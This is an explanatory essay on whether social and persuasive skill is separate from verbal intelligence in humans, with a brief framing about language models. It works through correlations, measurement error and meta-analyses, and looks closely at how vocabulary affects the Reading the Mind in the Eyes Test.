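# Whether persuasive and social skill is separate from verbal intelligence in humans, and what follows for language models

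## What it would mean for social skill and verbal ability to be separate

Verbal ability is skill with words, which psychologists measure with tests of vocabulary, comprehension, verbal reasoning and fluency. Social skill is a looser term that covers understanding other people, getting along with them and sometimes persuading them. People tend to assume that someone who speaks and reasons well can also understand and persuade others. Psychologists have been investigating whether this is true since about 1920, using tests, questionnaires, persuasion experiments, sales records and studies of patients with brain injuries.

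The same question arises about language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, which learn to produce text by predicting it. They write fluently, and anyone worried about AI systems manipulating people needs to know whether fluent models can also win over a particular person. Evidence from humans can show whether the two abilities have to go together in people, but it cannot settle the question for language models.

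Suppose an office wants to replace its old accounting system, and Ruth, who has run it for eleven years, objects. Miriam, an analyst, writes her an accurate, well-organised three-page memo that answers every objection. Ruth becomes more resistant. Daniel has a modest vocabulary and has trouble following long sentences. He has coffee with Ruth, notices that she goes quiet whenever they talk about next year, and guesses that she expects to lose her job. He asks her to run the changeover, and she agrees.

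If social skill were just verbal ability put to use, pairs like this should be very rare, or the story should have another explanation. Miriam may not have cared much whether Ruth came round, or Ruth may always have liked Daniel. Much of this field's vocabulary exists to distinguish such explanations.

### The abilities involved

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call what the scores have in common general mental ability, or g. A vocabulary score reflects both g and something specific to words, so a correlation between a vocabulary test and a test of social understanding may come mostly from g and have little to do with language itself.

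Social intelligence is the ability to understand other people and act effectively with them, as measured by tests with right and wrong answers. The idea goes back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who in 1920 distinguished skill with people from skill with ideas and skill with objects. Weis and Süß (2005), in *Social Intelligence*, point out that his definition covered both understanding people and acting wisely towards them, and that nearly all later definitions kept only one of the two. A person can have one ability without the other, for example by seeing exactly what a friend is afraid of but having no idea what to do about it. Weis and Süß propose a model in which several mental abilities contribute to social behaviour: understanding social situations, remembering facts about people, perceiving social cues quickly, and thinking of more than one reading of a situation. Social knowledge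 helps with all of these. Mood, personality, aims and the demands of the situation also affect behaviour, and Weis and Süß leave open how much each contributes.

Ability emotional intelligence is skill at perceiving, understanding and managing emotions, measured by performance. The word "ability" distinguishes it from what is measured by questionnaires in which people describe themselves. The review *Quantifying social performance* (2023) cites one that includes the item "I'm good at reading facial expressions". A person's answer to that is an opinion about their skill and may be wrong. Theory of mind is the narrower ability to work out what another person believes, wants or feels, as Daniel did over coffee. Persuasive skill is a person's tendency to shift people's attitudes or actions more than other persuaders would in the same situation. It may draw on all the abilities above without being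 the same as any of them.

### What an act of persuasion takes

Daniel's success looks like one event, but it breaks down into five steps, and they differ in how much they depend on words.

| Step | What Daniel does | What the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Read the person | Notices Ruth's silences and guesses what she fears | Words in part, to follow what she says; for her face and tone, perception of emotion; for the guess, theory of mind |
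| Choose an approach | Drops the cost argument and thinks of a role for her | Some verbal reasoning, together with knowledge of what people in her position mind about |
| Put it into words | Finds a sentence that she will understand and can accept | Mostly words, plus a sense of the listener |
| Deliver it | Speaks quietly, at a good moment, looking at her | Hardly any words: voice, gaze, posture, timing |
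| Adjust to the reply | Sees that she doubts the offer and says the manager has approved it | Words to follow and answer her, and quick reading of her reaction |

Miriam is better than Daniel at the third step. She has trouble with the first two, since she answered the objections Ruth had stated but missed the one that mattered.

*Social Skills Training for Schizophrenia* (Bellack, 2004) gives a more detailed list of social skills: the content of speech; the volume, rate, pitch and intonation of the voice; gaze, posture, facial expression, distance and movement; attention to cues and recognition of emotion; timing, turn-taking and giving encouragement; and knowledge of what a situation demands. Only the first entry is plainly a matter of choosing words. The list doesn't show how much each entry matters, and Bellack compiled it for patients whose difficulties often show in the voice and face.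 Still, it shows that a vocabulary test leaves out much of what happens in a conversation.

Written exchanges lack voice and facial expression, so the writer has to read the other person from text alone. Verbal ability should therefore count for more in writing than in face-to-face conversation.

The skills that persuasion requires also depend on the audience. A leaflet has to work on whoever picks it up, so its writer doesn't need to work out what any one person thinks or adjust to a reply. Targeted persuasion depends on finding out what a particular person believes or wants and adapting to it. Miriam might write an excellent leaflet, and an experimenter who has people write one message for a thousand strangers would find her persuasive, but would learn almost nothing about how well she can persuade Ruth.

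### Skill, willingness and outcome

Ruth's agreement can have many causes besides the skill of the person asking. The textbook chapter *Persuasion* uses the word only for intentional influence. A person asleep on a couch who makes a passer-by want a nap has not persuaded anyone. A speaker who tries to persuade someone and fails has still engaged in persuasion. These failures need to be counted because we can judge skill only by how often someone succeeds over many attempts, compared with other people under the same conditions. The conditions must be the same because a car dealer in a rich district may sell more than a better dealer in a poor one.

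Persuasion has outcomes that can be counted, such as sales, votes or changed survey answers, but most social encounters do not. *Quantifying social performance* calls this difficulty the criterion problem. It is hard to call a conversation correct or incorrect, as one can with an answer in arithmetic, so it is hard to check whether a test of social skill measures what it should.

Willingness to use a social skill is also separate from having it. Miriam may have guessed Ruth's fear but thought it improper to play on it. Bellack says a person can fail socially either because they lack the right behaviour or because they have it but don't use it when it is called for. Reasons for not using it include anxiety, other goals and an expectation of failure.

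Hyde and Grieve (2014), in *Able and willing*, looked for the same division in emotional manipulation. They took ten questionnaire items about being able to manipulate other people's emotions and reworded each one to ask about willingness. In the answers of 234 people, 193 of them women, the two sets of items formed distinct factors, meaning that answers rose and fell together more within each set than across the two. Antisocial and impulsive traits predicted willingness but not perceived ability. Because participants rated themselves, the result separates willingness from belief in one's ability, but the study did not measure actual ability.

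Ability tests aim to measure maximum performance, the best a person can do, while questionnaires mostly record typical performance, what the person usually does. People told to try hard on a vocabulary test generally do their best, but trying hard in a social situation can backfire, because paying close attention to one's own conduct can make a conversation go worse.

### Four senses of "separate"

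Researchers who call two abilities separate may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the abilities correlate at less than 1. At a correlation of 1, a person's standing on one ability would exactly predict their standing on the other, while at 0 it would not help predict it. If the true correlation between verbal ability and social skill were .50, and both followed a bell curve, about one in eight people two standard deviations above average in verbal ability would be below average in social skill. Roughly one person in forty-four reaches that verbal level. At a correlation of .80, the figure would drop from one in eight to about one in 260. One example like Miriam proves little, because such people can exist at any correlation below 1 and the size of the correlation determines how common they are.

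Measuring that size is harder than it looks, because every test contains error, and error pulls correlations towards zero. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. Charles Spearman, who devised the standard remedy, defended it on the ground that an uncorrected correlation, as Spearman (1910) put it, depends on "the mere efficiency" of measurement as much as on the things measured. His formula is:

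corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second test)

Suppose a vocabulary test has a reliability of .90, a social test has a reliability of .40, and their scores correlate at .30. The product of the reliabilities is .36, and its square root is .60, so the corrected correlation is .30 ÷ .60 = .50. If the social test also had a reliability of .90, the corrected correlation would be only .33. A low correlation between a reliable test and an unreliable one is therefore weak evidence that two abilities differ.

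Schmidt and Hunter (1999), in *Theory Testing and Measurement Error*, show how much uncorrected correlations can mislead. In their hypothetical example, one researcher reports a correlation of .45 from tests with reliabilities of .90, and another reports .30 from tests with reliabilities of .60. Corrected for measurement error, both correlations are .50, so the results do not conflict. If two tests measure the same ability under different names, their corrected correlation should average 1, though sampling error will push about half the estimates above 1.

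A researcher who underestimates a test's reliability will overcorrect the correlation. Osborne (2003), in *Effect Sizes and the Disattenuation of Correlation and Regression Coefficients*, recommends reporting both the corrected and uncorrected correlations, and looking for better measures or other methods when reliability falls below .70. The invented social test's reliability is well below that. The formula also doesn't correct for a narrow sample. If all the participants are students with high verbal scores, verbal ability varies little, and its correlation with anything else tends to shrink.

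A more practical sense of "separate" is incremental validity, which is how much a test improves a prediction already based on other tests. An employer who has applicants' verbal scores might want to know whether adding a social test would better predict who will sell. A social test can measure a distinct ability and still not improve the prediction. Suppose social skill correlates at .60 with verbal ability, verbal ability at .50 with sales, and social skill at .30 with sales. Since .60 × .50 = .30, verbal ability accounts for the whole correlation between social skill and sales. The social test therefore adds nothing to the prediction, even though its correlation with verbal ability is well below 1.

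Measurement error can also produce the opposite mistake. In one of Osborne's worked examples, three measures all correlate with one another at .70. If the three are a social test, a verbal test and sales, the social test still correlates with sales at .41 when verbal scores are held constant, so it seems to make a substantial contribution of its own. But if the verbal test has a reliability of .70, correcting for its error reduces that correlation to zero, because the social test was only picking up verbal ability that the verbal test missed. Schmidt and Hunter report making this mistake with real data. In their work with a colleague, verbal, spatial and quantitative aptitude each seemed to improve predictions of job performance beyond general mental ability, but the improvements disappeared when the three researchers corrected for measurement error.

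Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects the mind, look for a double dissociation: one patient with ability A impaired and B spared, and another with the reverse. A single patient whose injury impairs social judgement but leaves vocabulary intact is weak evidence that the two are separate, because social judgement may simply be more fragile, so that any damage shows there first. A second patient with impaired vocabulary and intact social judgement rules out that explanation.

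A double dissociation doesn't show how abilities correlate in healthy people. The strengths of a person's left and right legs are closely correlated, yet either leg can break without the other. A double dissociation is also weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it seems. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater (2003) describes one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. Nobody concludes from this that people have two digestive systems, since the same system handles both foods, apart from some small chemical differences.

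Another of Chater's examples involves back-up strategies. A person with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but cannot write on a blackboard, while a person with injured legs can write from a chair but cannot pick fruit, even though people normally use their hands and legs for both tasks. Something similar could happen with social skill if a patient who can no longer read faces quickly can reason out in words what people probably feel. In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, researchers damaged a simple electrical system piece by piece and concluded that even when a system has real parts, double dissociations typically fail to reveal them. Patients can still be informative, but each case needs an argument about what the injury disrupted.

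The last sense is separate trainability, where practice improves one ability and leaves the other unchanged. Two abilities can be separately trainable even if they are highly correlated. Children who spell well also tend to do well at arithmetic, but a month of spelling drills will still improve mainly their spelling. Failure to train an ability does not show that it is part of the other, because a distinct ability can also be hard to train. Bellack holds that experience or training can modify virtually all social behaviour, but a change in behaviour may be narrower than a change in ability, and researchers have not yet established how far a skill learned in one social setting carries over to another. For example, a course might teach Miriam to look up from her notes and pause for questions without making her any better at guessing what Ruth is afraid of.

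## Correlations between social, emotional and verbal tests

The most direct way to find out whether verbal and social ability are related is to give the same people tests of both and correlate the scores. In early studies, tests of social intelligence seemed to measure little besides general mental ability. This discouraged researchers, and for decades few studied social intelligence as a separate ability. Later studies found much lower correlations, but they also raised doubts about whether the social tests all measure the same thing.

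### Why the first tests failed

Edward Thorndike proposed social intelligence in 1920 and gave it equal rank with academic intelligence. One of the first tests of it was the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, whose makers defined social intelligence as the ability to get along with others. A later, shorter version, described by Weis and Süß, has five parts, none of which requires getting along with anyone. People solve a social problem, recognise faces they saw earlier, mark statements about human behaviour as true or false, pick the mental state that a remark expresses, and choose the best ending for a joke.

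Scores on a test of a supposedly new ability should correlate with other tests of that ability, and less strongly with tests of different abilities. The George Washington test met neither requirement, because its scores correlated at up to .70 with verbal intelligence and researchers found no evidence that they correlated with other measures of social intelligence.

Bryan and Mayer (2021) recount in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?* how results like these nearly ended the field. Robert Thorndike, Edward's son, reviewed the work with his colleague Stein in 1937. By then, many researchers had tried and failed to show that social intelligence differed from what they called abstract intelligence. In 1960 Lee Cronbach, an authority on psychological testing, wrote that past attempts were enough to show that "this line of approach is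 fruitless".

In a 1978 study, Keating used three written tests of social intelligence and three academic tests. The social tests correlated no more closely with one another than with the academic tests. They also predicted peers' ratings of a person's social effectiveness no better than the academic tests did.

Social intelligence may just be general intelligence applied to people, or psychologists may have written ordinary reasoning tests with social subject matter. Murphy and Hall (2010), in *Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity*, point out that the early tests all relied on reasoning about typical or appropriate behaviour. In the Chapin Social Insight Test, for instance, people read about a social situation and choose the most insightful of four interpretations. People who are good at interpreting written passages have an advantage on this test, regardless of how they behave around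 other people.

### Tests with fewer words

In the 1960s, Maureen O'Sullivan and J. P. Guilford tried to avoid the problem by building tests mostly out of pictures. Guilford's theory divided the intellect into 120 abilities, 30 of them social. In one task, people choose a facial expression that belongs with three others. In another, they pick the photograph or cartoon that completes a story. As they had hoped, O'Sullivan and Guilford reported no substantial correlations between the tests and general intellectual ability.

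Later researchers got mixed results with the same tests. In 1982 Probst found support for a separate social ability, but different types of social measures did not form a single factor. In 1991 Riggio and two colleagues gave people four of the tests and a vocabulary test. All five fell on one factor, meaning people who did well on one tended to do well on the rest. Murphy and Hall list the picture tests among those that correlated highly with general intelligence.

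One reason may be that picture tests still involve solving a puzzle, even though they require no reading. Weis and Süß cite an argument by Schneider, Ackerman and Kanfer that social tasks overlap with academic ones when the material is unfamiliar, contradicts what people expect or has a rigid structure. Choosing the missing cartoon from a set of four is highly structured and resembles the pattern-completion problems in many intelligence tests.

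In 1995, Wong and colleagues measured each ability in several ways, including written tasks, pictures and ratings, to estimate how much of the agreement between scores came from the format. They also filmed men and women meeting for the first time and rated how effectively each person behaved. After they accounted for format, skill at reading social cues correlated more strongly with academic intelligence (.67) than with behaviour in the filmed meetings (.54). In a second study, they separated social insight and social knowledge from academic intelligence, though both still correlated positively with it.

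Social skill tends to look more distinct from academic intelligence when researchers observe people interacting with someone. In 1983, Ford and Tisak rated people's conduct in an interview, and their social measures correlated more strongly with one another than with academic tests. A year later, Frederiksen, Carlson and Ward had participants play a doctor interviewing a patient. Performance had few substantial correlations with academic intelligence, and some of those were negative. Weis and Süß find the negative correlations suspicious because any form of intelligence should correlate at least slightly positively with other mental abilities. They add that success in an interview may not carry over to other social situations.

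In 2006 the psychologist Frank Landy called the search for social intelligence "long, frustrating, and fruitless". Weis (2008) quotes him in *Theory and Measurement of Social Intelligence as a Cognitive Performance Construct* before describing a new attempt to measure it, the Magdeburg test. The test measures social understanding, memory for social information and speed at spotting social cues, using text, speech, pictures and video so that no single medium dominates. The material comes from recordings of real people's everyday lives. To test social understanding, participants followed eight of these people through a series of scenes and rated what each one felt and thought and how they related to the others present. A rating scored higher the closer it came to the person's own account.

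Social understanding correlated with reasoning at .00 among 126 students and at .14 in a more varied sample of adults. Social memory correlated more strongly with ordinary memory, at .42 in the students and .67 in the adults, so remembering facts about people may depend largely on having a good memory. Social understanding and social memory correlated only weakly with each other, at .35 in the students and .20 in the adults, and Weis found no general social ability underlying them in the adult sample.

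Social understanding had a correlation of .00 with reasoning, but it also did not show the expected correlation with another measure of social skill, a test of sensitivity to nonverbal cues. This could mean that social understanding is a distinct ability, or the scores may partly reflect something peculiar to the test, such as how closely a participant resembles the eight people on the recordings. The reasoning score also combines verbal, numerical and figural problems, so it doesn't measure verbal ability alone.

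### Pooling the correlations

Correlations from single studies of a hundred or so people are unstable, and these studies also used different tests. Bryan and Mayer therefore carried out a meta-analysis, pooling 2,322 correlations from 87 studies published between 1930 and 2020, with about 24,600 participants in all. They left out self-rating questionnaires and corrected every correlation for measurement error.

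Bryan and Mayer sorted the tests by what people have to reason about. The people-centred group covers social intelligence, emotional intelligence and personal intelligence, which is the ability to understand personality in oneself and others. The thing-centred group covers spatial ability, number and abstract reasoning. They put vocabulary, comprehension, reading and retrieval from long-term memory in a mixed group, because words can be about people or things.

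People-centred tests correlated at .43 with one another, .36 with the mixed group and .29 with the thing-centred group. Bryan and Mayer conclude that people-centred abilities are partly distinct, and the steady decline from .43 to .29 fits that view. But people-centred tests were much less closely related to one another than thing-centred tests, which correlated at .74, and the drop from .43 to .36 is small. Bryan and Mayer also acknowledge that verbal tests might fall in the middle only because people need some verbal ability to understand the questions in the other two groups.

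The averages conceal large differences among the people-centred tests:

| Tests compared | Corrected correlation | 95% interval | Number of correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social intelligence with comprehension and knowledge | .38 | .32 to .44 | 169 |
| Social intelligence with other tests of social intelligence | .33 | .28 to .38 | 621 |
| Social intelligence with emotional intelligence | .23 | .07 to .37 | 21 |
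| Emotional intelligence with comprehension and knowledge | .35 | .29 to .41 | 173 |
| Emotional intelligence with other tests of emotional intelligence | .50 | .45 to .54 | 440 |
| Personal intelligence with comprehension and knowledge | .41 | .14 to .62 | 6 |
| Personal intelligence with emotional intelligence | .70 | .40 to .87 | 3 |

"Comprehension and knowledge" is the closest of these categories to verbal ability, and most of its tests measure vocabulary or verbal reasoning. Its correlation with social intelligence was .38, well below 1. Much of that correlation may come from general intelligence (g), since social intelligence also correlated at .30 with abstract reasoning and .29 with spatial ability.

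The correlation of .23 between social and emotional intelligence is a problem for the idea of a single social ability. If one ability lay behind both kinds of test, the two should correlate more closely with each other than with vocabulary. Instead, each correlated more closely with comprehension and knowledge, at .38 and .35. If verbal knowledge were the only connection between the two tests, they would still correlate at about .38 × .35 = .13. When verbal knowledge is held constant, the correlation between social and emotional intelligence falls from .23 to about .11.

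That estimate is rough because it combines correlations from different samples, and the .23 comes from only 468 people. Even at the top of its interval, social and emotional intelligence would be no more closely related to each other than social intelligence is to verbal knowledge. "Social skill" may therefore cover several abilities, each with its own relation to language. Emotional and personal intelligence seem the most likely to belong together, although their correlation of .70 comes from only 352 people.

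Bryan and Mayer also ran an exploratory factor analysis, a method for finding groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together. Emotional and personal intelligence formed one group, while social intelligence was grouped with reading and writing. This is weak support for the old suspicion that social intelligence is a verbal ability, because the link between social intelligence and reading and writing came from a single sample of 646 people who took the George Washington test, where the corrected correlation was .78. Bryan and Mayer also had to analyse a smaller set of abilities, because the software kept producing impossible values for the full set.

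### Understanding emotions and recognising them

Most research on ability emotional intelligence divides it into four branches: perceiving emotions, using them to help with thinking, understanding how they arise and change, and managing them. Sally Olderbak presented a meta-analysis of how each branch relates to fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) and crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge, including knowledge of words) at the 2019 Association for Psychological Science session *Recent Advances in Research on the Ability Model of Emotional Intelligence*. It covered 352 correlations and 15,333 people.

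Understanding emotions correlated at .43 with fluid and crystallised intelligence combined, while the other branches of emotional intelligence correlated at about .20. The gap makes sense because understanding emotions involves knowing, for example, what disappointment is and what tends to cause it, and people learn much of that through language. But each branch correlated about equally with fluid and crystallised intelligence. If vocabulary were the main link, the correlation with crystallised intelligence should have been higher.

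For a 2014 paper, MacCann and three colleagues gave 688 students an emotional intelligence test and a large set of cognitive tests, then compared statistical models of how the scores were related. In the best-fitting model, perceiving, understanding and managing emotions formed a separate emotional ability beneath general mental ability, at the same level as verbal or spatial ability. Other researchers later found the same structure using different emotional tests.

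The ability to recognise emotions in a face or voice is only weakly related to general intelligence. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between emotion recognition ability and intelligence* (Schlegel et al., 2019) found an average correlation of .19 across 471 results from 133 samples. Emotion recognition was unrelated to scores on college admission tests such as the SAT.

Murphy and Hall had found the same figure, .19, across 38 samples with 2,988 participants. They covered a wider set of judgements about strangers, including their emotions, their personality, whether they were lying and what they meant to convey. Participants had to see or hear the strangers, and Murphy and Hall excluded any test that relied on written descriptions. Their evidence is therefore about judging people without much help from text.

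Correlations varied widely between studies. In six samples, scores on the Profile of Nonverbal Sensitivity, which uses short clips of a woman's face, body and voice, had correlations with cognitive tests ranging from −.02 to .18. At the other extreme, vocabulary correlated at .50 with a test in which people respond to filmed conversations between a manager and a subordinate. Verbal skill could directly help people on that test, because they have to compose replies and descriptions.

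Murphy and Hall averaged the reported correlations without correcting for measurement error. Emotion recognition tests have an average reliability of .73, according to Bryan and Mayer. If the intelligence tests had a reliability of .85, the corrected average correlation would be about .24. The ability to judge strangers quickly and accurately is therefore only weakly related to intelligence, and more weakly than the ability to understand why people feel as they do.

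### What a correlation of .38 means for one person

Suppose verbal ability and social intelligence both follow a bell curve and the true correlation between them is .38. Someone at the 90th percentile for verbal ability is 1.28 standard deviations above average. The best guess for that person's social intelligence is .38 × 1.28 = 0.49, or about half a standard deviation above average.

Individual social scores vary widely around that guess, with a standard deviation of √(1 − .38²) = 0.92. The average is 0.49 ÷ 0.92 = 0.53 of these standard deviations below the guess. About 30% of a bell curve lies below that point, so this verbally gifted person has roughly a 30% chance of being below the median socially. The chance would be 50% if the two abilities were unrelated, and about 10% if they correlated at .70.

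Extreme mismatches are much rarer. The person has about a 3% chance of being in the bottom tenth socially, which would mean falling 1.91 standard deviations below the predicted score. With no correlation, the chance would be 10%. The chance of being in the top tenth both verbally and socially is about 20%.

It would therefore not be unusual for Miriam, the analyst whose memo made Ruth more resistant, to be somewhat below average with people. Among thirty employees at her verbal level, about nine would be, and probably only one would be in the bottom tenth.

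### Whether the tests are good enough

The low correlations may be partly due to unreliable tests. The social intelligence tests in Bryan and Mayer's collection had an average reliability of .63, compared with .74 for emotional intelligence tests and .87 for personal intelligence tests. Some had reliabilities as low as .10.

Unreliability alone cannot explain the result, because Bryan and Mayer had already corrected for it. For the true correlation between social intelligence and verbal knowledge to be 1, they would have had to put the average reliability of the social tests at .63 when it was really about .09. For a true correlation of .70, the real average would have to be about .19. An occasional test may be that unreliable, but an error that large in the average is hard to believe.

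Results from the more reliable tests are also evidence against the objection. Tests of personal intelligence, which had an average reliability of .87, correlated at .41 with comprehension and knowledge, though the interval around that estimate is wide. If the true correlation were nearly perfect and poor measurement were lowering it, these tests should have produced a correlation much closer to 1.

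Emotion recognition seems to correlate more strongly with intelligence when it is measured better. Schlegel and colleagues found higher correlations when the tests were more reliable and when they combined face, voice and body. *The structure of multi-modal emotion recognition ability*, a study of 218 people, combined several tests of emotion recognition with tests of recognising faces. What these tests had in common correlated at .40 with a brief measure of verbal intelligence. That is about twice the usual figure of .19, so poor tests probably have hidden part of the relationship, but it is only about as high as the .38 for social intelligence.

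The choice of participants may have lowered the correlations too. University students took part in 58 of the 87 studies that Bryan and Mayer pooled. If the spread of verbal ability in the samples was 70% of the spread in the whole population, a correlation of .38 in the samples would correspond to about .51 in the population. The chance that someone at the 90th percentile verbally is below the median socially would then fall from 30% to about 23%.

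Even a reliable test can measure the wrong thing. Tests of social intelligence correlate at only .33 with one another after correction, no higher than they correlate with verbal knowledge. Some disagreement is expected because one test may cover memory for faces and another the meaning of a remark. The .38 is therefore an average over tests of rather different skills, and a person might score below the median on one and well above it on another.

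Emotional intelligence tests also lack a clear standard for right answers, which *Putting 'Emotional Intelligences' in Their Place* lists among the main criticisms of them. A vocabulary test can rely on a dictionary, but a test about feelings has to rely on what most people say, what experts say or what the person whose feelings are being judged reports. The choice affects the scores. When Weis marked the same answers both by that person's own report and by the majority view of the participants, the two sets of scores correlated at .31 to .78, and agreement was lowest for written material. If most participants thought a smiling but miserable colleague was happy, someone who spotted the misery would get full marks by the colleague's own report but lose them by the majority view.

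## How vocabulary enters tests of social understanding

Most tests of social understanding use words in the questions, the answers or both. People who don't know a word can lose points even if they understand other people well. Scores on vocabulary and social tests could therefore correlate even if the two abilities were unrelated.

Psychologists have studied this problem most closely in the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 1997 and revised in 2001. People look at 36 photographs of pairs of eyes and choose which of four words best describes what each person is thinking or feeling. The test is the most popular measure of theory of mind in adults. Kim, Kaduthodil and colleagues (2024), in *Multiracial Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (MRMET)*, counted more than 7,400 citations of the 2001 paper.

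### Knowing the face but not the word

Earlier theory of mind tests were too easy for adults, and so were most tests of facial expression, since nearly everyone recognises a smile. Baron-Cohen and colleagues made their test harder by showing only the eyes and by replacing basic emotions such as anger with states such as "reflective" and "scheming". Test-takers then had to recognise subtler expressions, but they also had to know less common words.

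*The Eyes Test as a Measure of Individual Differences* (Peterson and Miller, 2012) gives an example in which the right answer is "skeptical" and the wrong ones are "indifferent", "embarrassed" and "dispirited". Suppose Daniel, who won Ruth over but has a modest vocabulary, sees at once that the man in the photograph doubts what he is hearing. Of the four words, Daniel knows only "embarrassed". He rules it out and has a one-in-three chance of guessing the right answer from the rest.

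Miriam knows all four words but is worse than Daniel at reading the face. She can see only that the man is neither embarrassed nor sad, so she guesses between "skeptical" and "indifferent" and has a one-in-two chance of being right. She is more likely than Daniel to answer correctly, even though he understood the man better.

Some items use easier words. *Assessing metarepresentational abilities in adolescence* describes one with the choices "playful", "comforting", "irritated" and "bored", all of which Daniel would know. The test also comes with a glossary, but people have to stop to use it, and a short definition may not tell them whether "pensive" or "preoccupied" fits a face better.

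### How much vocabulary matters

Baron-Cohen and colleagues found no significant correlation between the revised Eyes Test and intelligence, and concluded that the two were independent. Peterson and Miller, among others, doubted this. They gave 42 students 29 of the test's items, along with tests of vocabulary, nonverbal reasoning and memory for faces. The students had the glossary and were encouraged to use it, but their vocabulary scores still correlated at .49 with their Eyes Test scores. The correlation was .18 for nonverbal reasoning and .01 for memory for faces.

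Recognising a face seen earlier is different from reading its expression, so the .01 doesn't show that skill with faces is irrelevant. The estimate for vocabulary is also rough, because there were only 42 students. Its 95% interval runs from about .22 to .69, and the difference between .49 and .18 isn't quite statistically significant.

Baker, Peterson and colleagues (2014), in *Eyes and IQ*, pooled 77 correlations between the Eyes Test and intelligence, from 3,583 participants, and found an average of .24. They had expected verbal ability to matter more than nonverbal ability, but the correlations were similar, at .24 for verbal and .25 for nonverbal. This is good evidence that unfamiliar words are not the main reason Eyes Test scores correlate with intelligence, since nonverbal tasks such as completing a visual pattern don't require a large vocabulary. However, the intervals around both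 figures are wide enough to allow for a modest difference, and correlations in individual samples ranged from −.34 to .80.

In *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test* (2015), Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues gave the Eyes Test to 484 adults online, picked out ten items that measured a single ability reasonably well, and gave those ten to another 210 adults. Both groups also took a synonym vocabulary test and a test of recognising emotions in whole faces. *Sty in the Mind's Eye* (2021) later pooled Eyes Test results from 61 studies with 8,611 people. All the correlations below allow for measurement error.

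| Evidence | Eyes Test with vocabulary | Eyes Test with emotion perception |
|---|---|---|
| Olderbak and colleagues, 484 adults | .49 | .34 |
| Olderbak and colleagues, 210 adults | .62 | .29 |
| *Sty in the Mind's Eye*, 61 studies | .32 | .48 |

Olderbak and colleagues' results suggest that the Eyes Test is more closely related to vocabulary than to reading emotions, while the pooled results suggest the reverse. Based on the squared correlations, the Eyes Test shares about 10% of its reliable variation with vocabulary in the pooled results, compared with 24% and 38% in the two online samples.

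The choice of ten items doesn't seem to explain the gap. They include "despondent", "contemplative" and "pensive", so they may partly share a reliance on vocabulary, but the full test gave a similar correlation of .54. Olderbak and colleagues warn, however, that their model fitted the full test too poorly for that figure to mean much. The emotion test may explain more of the gap. Its only answers were happy, sad, angry and fearful, so it may have missed the finer distinctions that the Eyes Test requires. The pooled estimate deserves more weight because it draws on many samples and several tests, though a correlation that Olderbak and colleagues found twice is unlikely to be due to chance.

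Even the pooled correlation may not be due to people not knowing the test's words. In *Verbal Fluency and Mental-State Recognition in Ecuadorian Adults* (Poenitz, Merizalde and Meneses Meneses, 2026), 390 adults in Quito named as many animals as they could in a minute. The number they named correlated at .24 with their Eyes Test scores, almost exactly the uncorrected average for vocabulary (.25) in *Sty in the Mind's Eye*. People can name animals without knowing what "despondent" means, but they have to find words quickly, which may also help them choose among four descriptions of a face.

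Hafner, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-site psychometric evaluation of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes*, found more direct evidence that the answer words matter. They asked 640 students at three American universities how familiar they were with the words, and familiarity was related to performance. Olderbak and colleagues had found only a weak correlation (.10) between how common an item's answer word is and how well people do on that item. But how often a word appears in print is a crude guide to whether a particular person knows it.

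Hafner and colleagues also had the students rate how well each of the four words described each photograph. In a quarter of the items, a wrong answer fitted about as well as the right one. A large vocabulary helps little on these items, since someone who knows all four words can still lose the point by choosing an equally good description. Such items make scores less accurate, which tends to lower their correlation with vocabulary.

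### Stories, workplace scenes and majority answers

Many other theory of mind tests rely on language more than the Eyes Test does. In the Hinting Task, people hear a remark such as "I want to wear that blue shirt but it's very creased". They have to understand the sentence, recognise that the speaker wants someone to iron the shirt, and put this into words. In the Faux Pas Task, they read about a social blunder and identify it. In the Strange Stories test, they work out from a written story what someone is thinking.

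The figures Baker and colleagues collected don't clearly show that these tests correlate with intelligence more strongly than the Eyes Test does, although they reasonably expected this. In groups without a diagnosis, Strange Stories correlated with intelligence at .18 and .22, and the Faux Pas Task at .24, about the same as the Eyes Test. The Hinting Task correlated with verbal ability at .54 in a group of people with schizophrenia. All these samples were small, and several of the studies measured general intelligence rather than verbal ability, so the figures don't show how much the language of the stories contributes.

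The Eyes Test correlates with other theory of mind tests at .39 after correction, according to *Sty in the Mind's Eye*. Vocabulary probably can't account for all of this. The Eyes Test correlates with vocabulary at .32, so even if the other tests correlated with it at .50, their shared reliance on vocabulary would produce a correlation of only .32 × .50 = .16. The rest would have to come from something else the tests share, such as an ability to work out what people think and feel.

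Written situational judgement tests raise a similar problem. People read about a situation, often at work, and choose the best of several responses. An item about Ruth might mention that she goes quiet whenever colleagues talk about next year. Comparing four carefully worded replies would suit Miriam. Daniel would lose the advantage he had over coffee, because people would read about Ruth's silences instead of having to notice them.

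Scoring by consensus is another way vocabulary can affect the result. The photographs in the Eyes Test come from magazines, so nobody knows what the people in them were thinking. According to *Does Having a Sibling Affect Autistic People's Empathy?*, the developers kept an item if at least five of eight judges agreed on the best word and no more than two chose any one of the wrong words. They then checked the answers in a larger sample.

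To score well, people therefore have to use words as most others do. Someone who thinks "pensive" means sad could read a face the same way the judges did and still give a different answer. The same person would lose a point for that word on a vocabulary test, because the right answer there also depends on how other people use it.

### Reducing the effect of words

The simplest remedy is to use easier words. Kim and colleagues built a new version of the test in which the faces were more racially varied and the correct answers were at or below an American fifth-grade reading level, so "confused" might replace "baffled". They filmed actors portraying each word, so the correct answer was the word the actor was portraying rather than one chosen by vote.

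Kim and colleagues expected their new Eyes Test to depend somewhat less on vocabulary than the original, but their five-item vocabulary test, with a reliability of .36, was a weak way to check. The new Eyes Test had a reliability of .71, so even a perfect relationship between the two abilities would have produced an observed correlation of only about .50. They also chose items partly for their correlation with a short form of the original test, which may have carried over some of its reliance on vocabulary.

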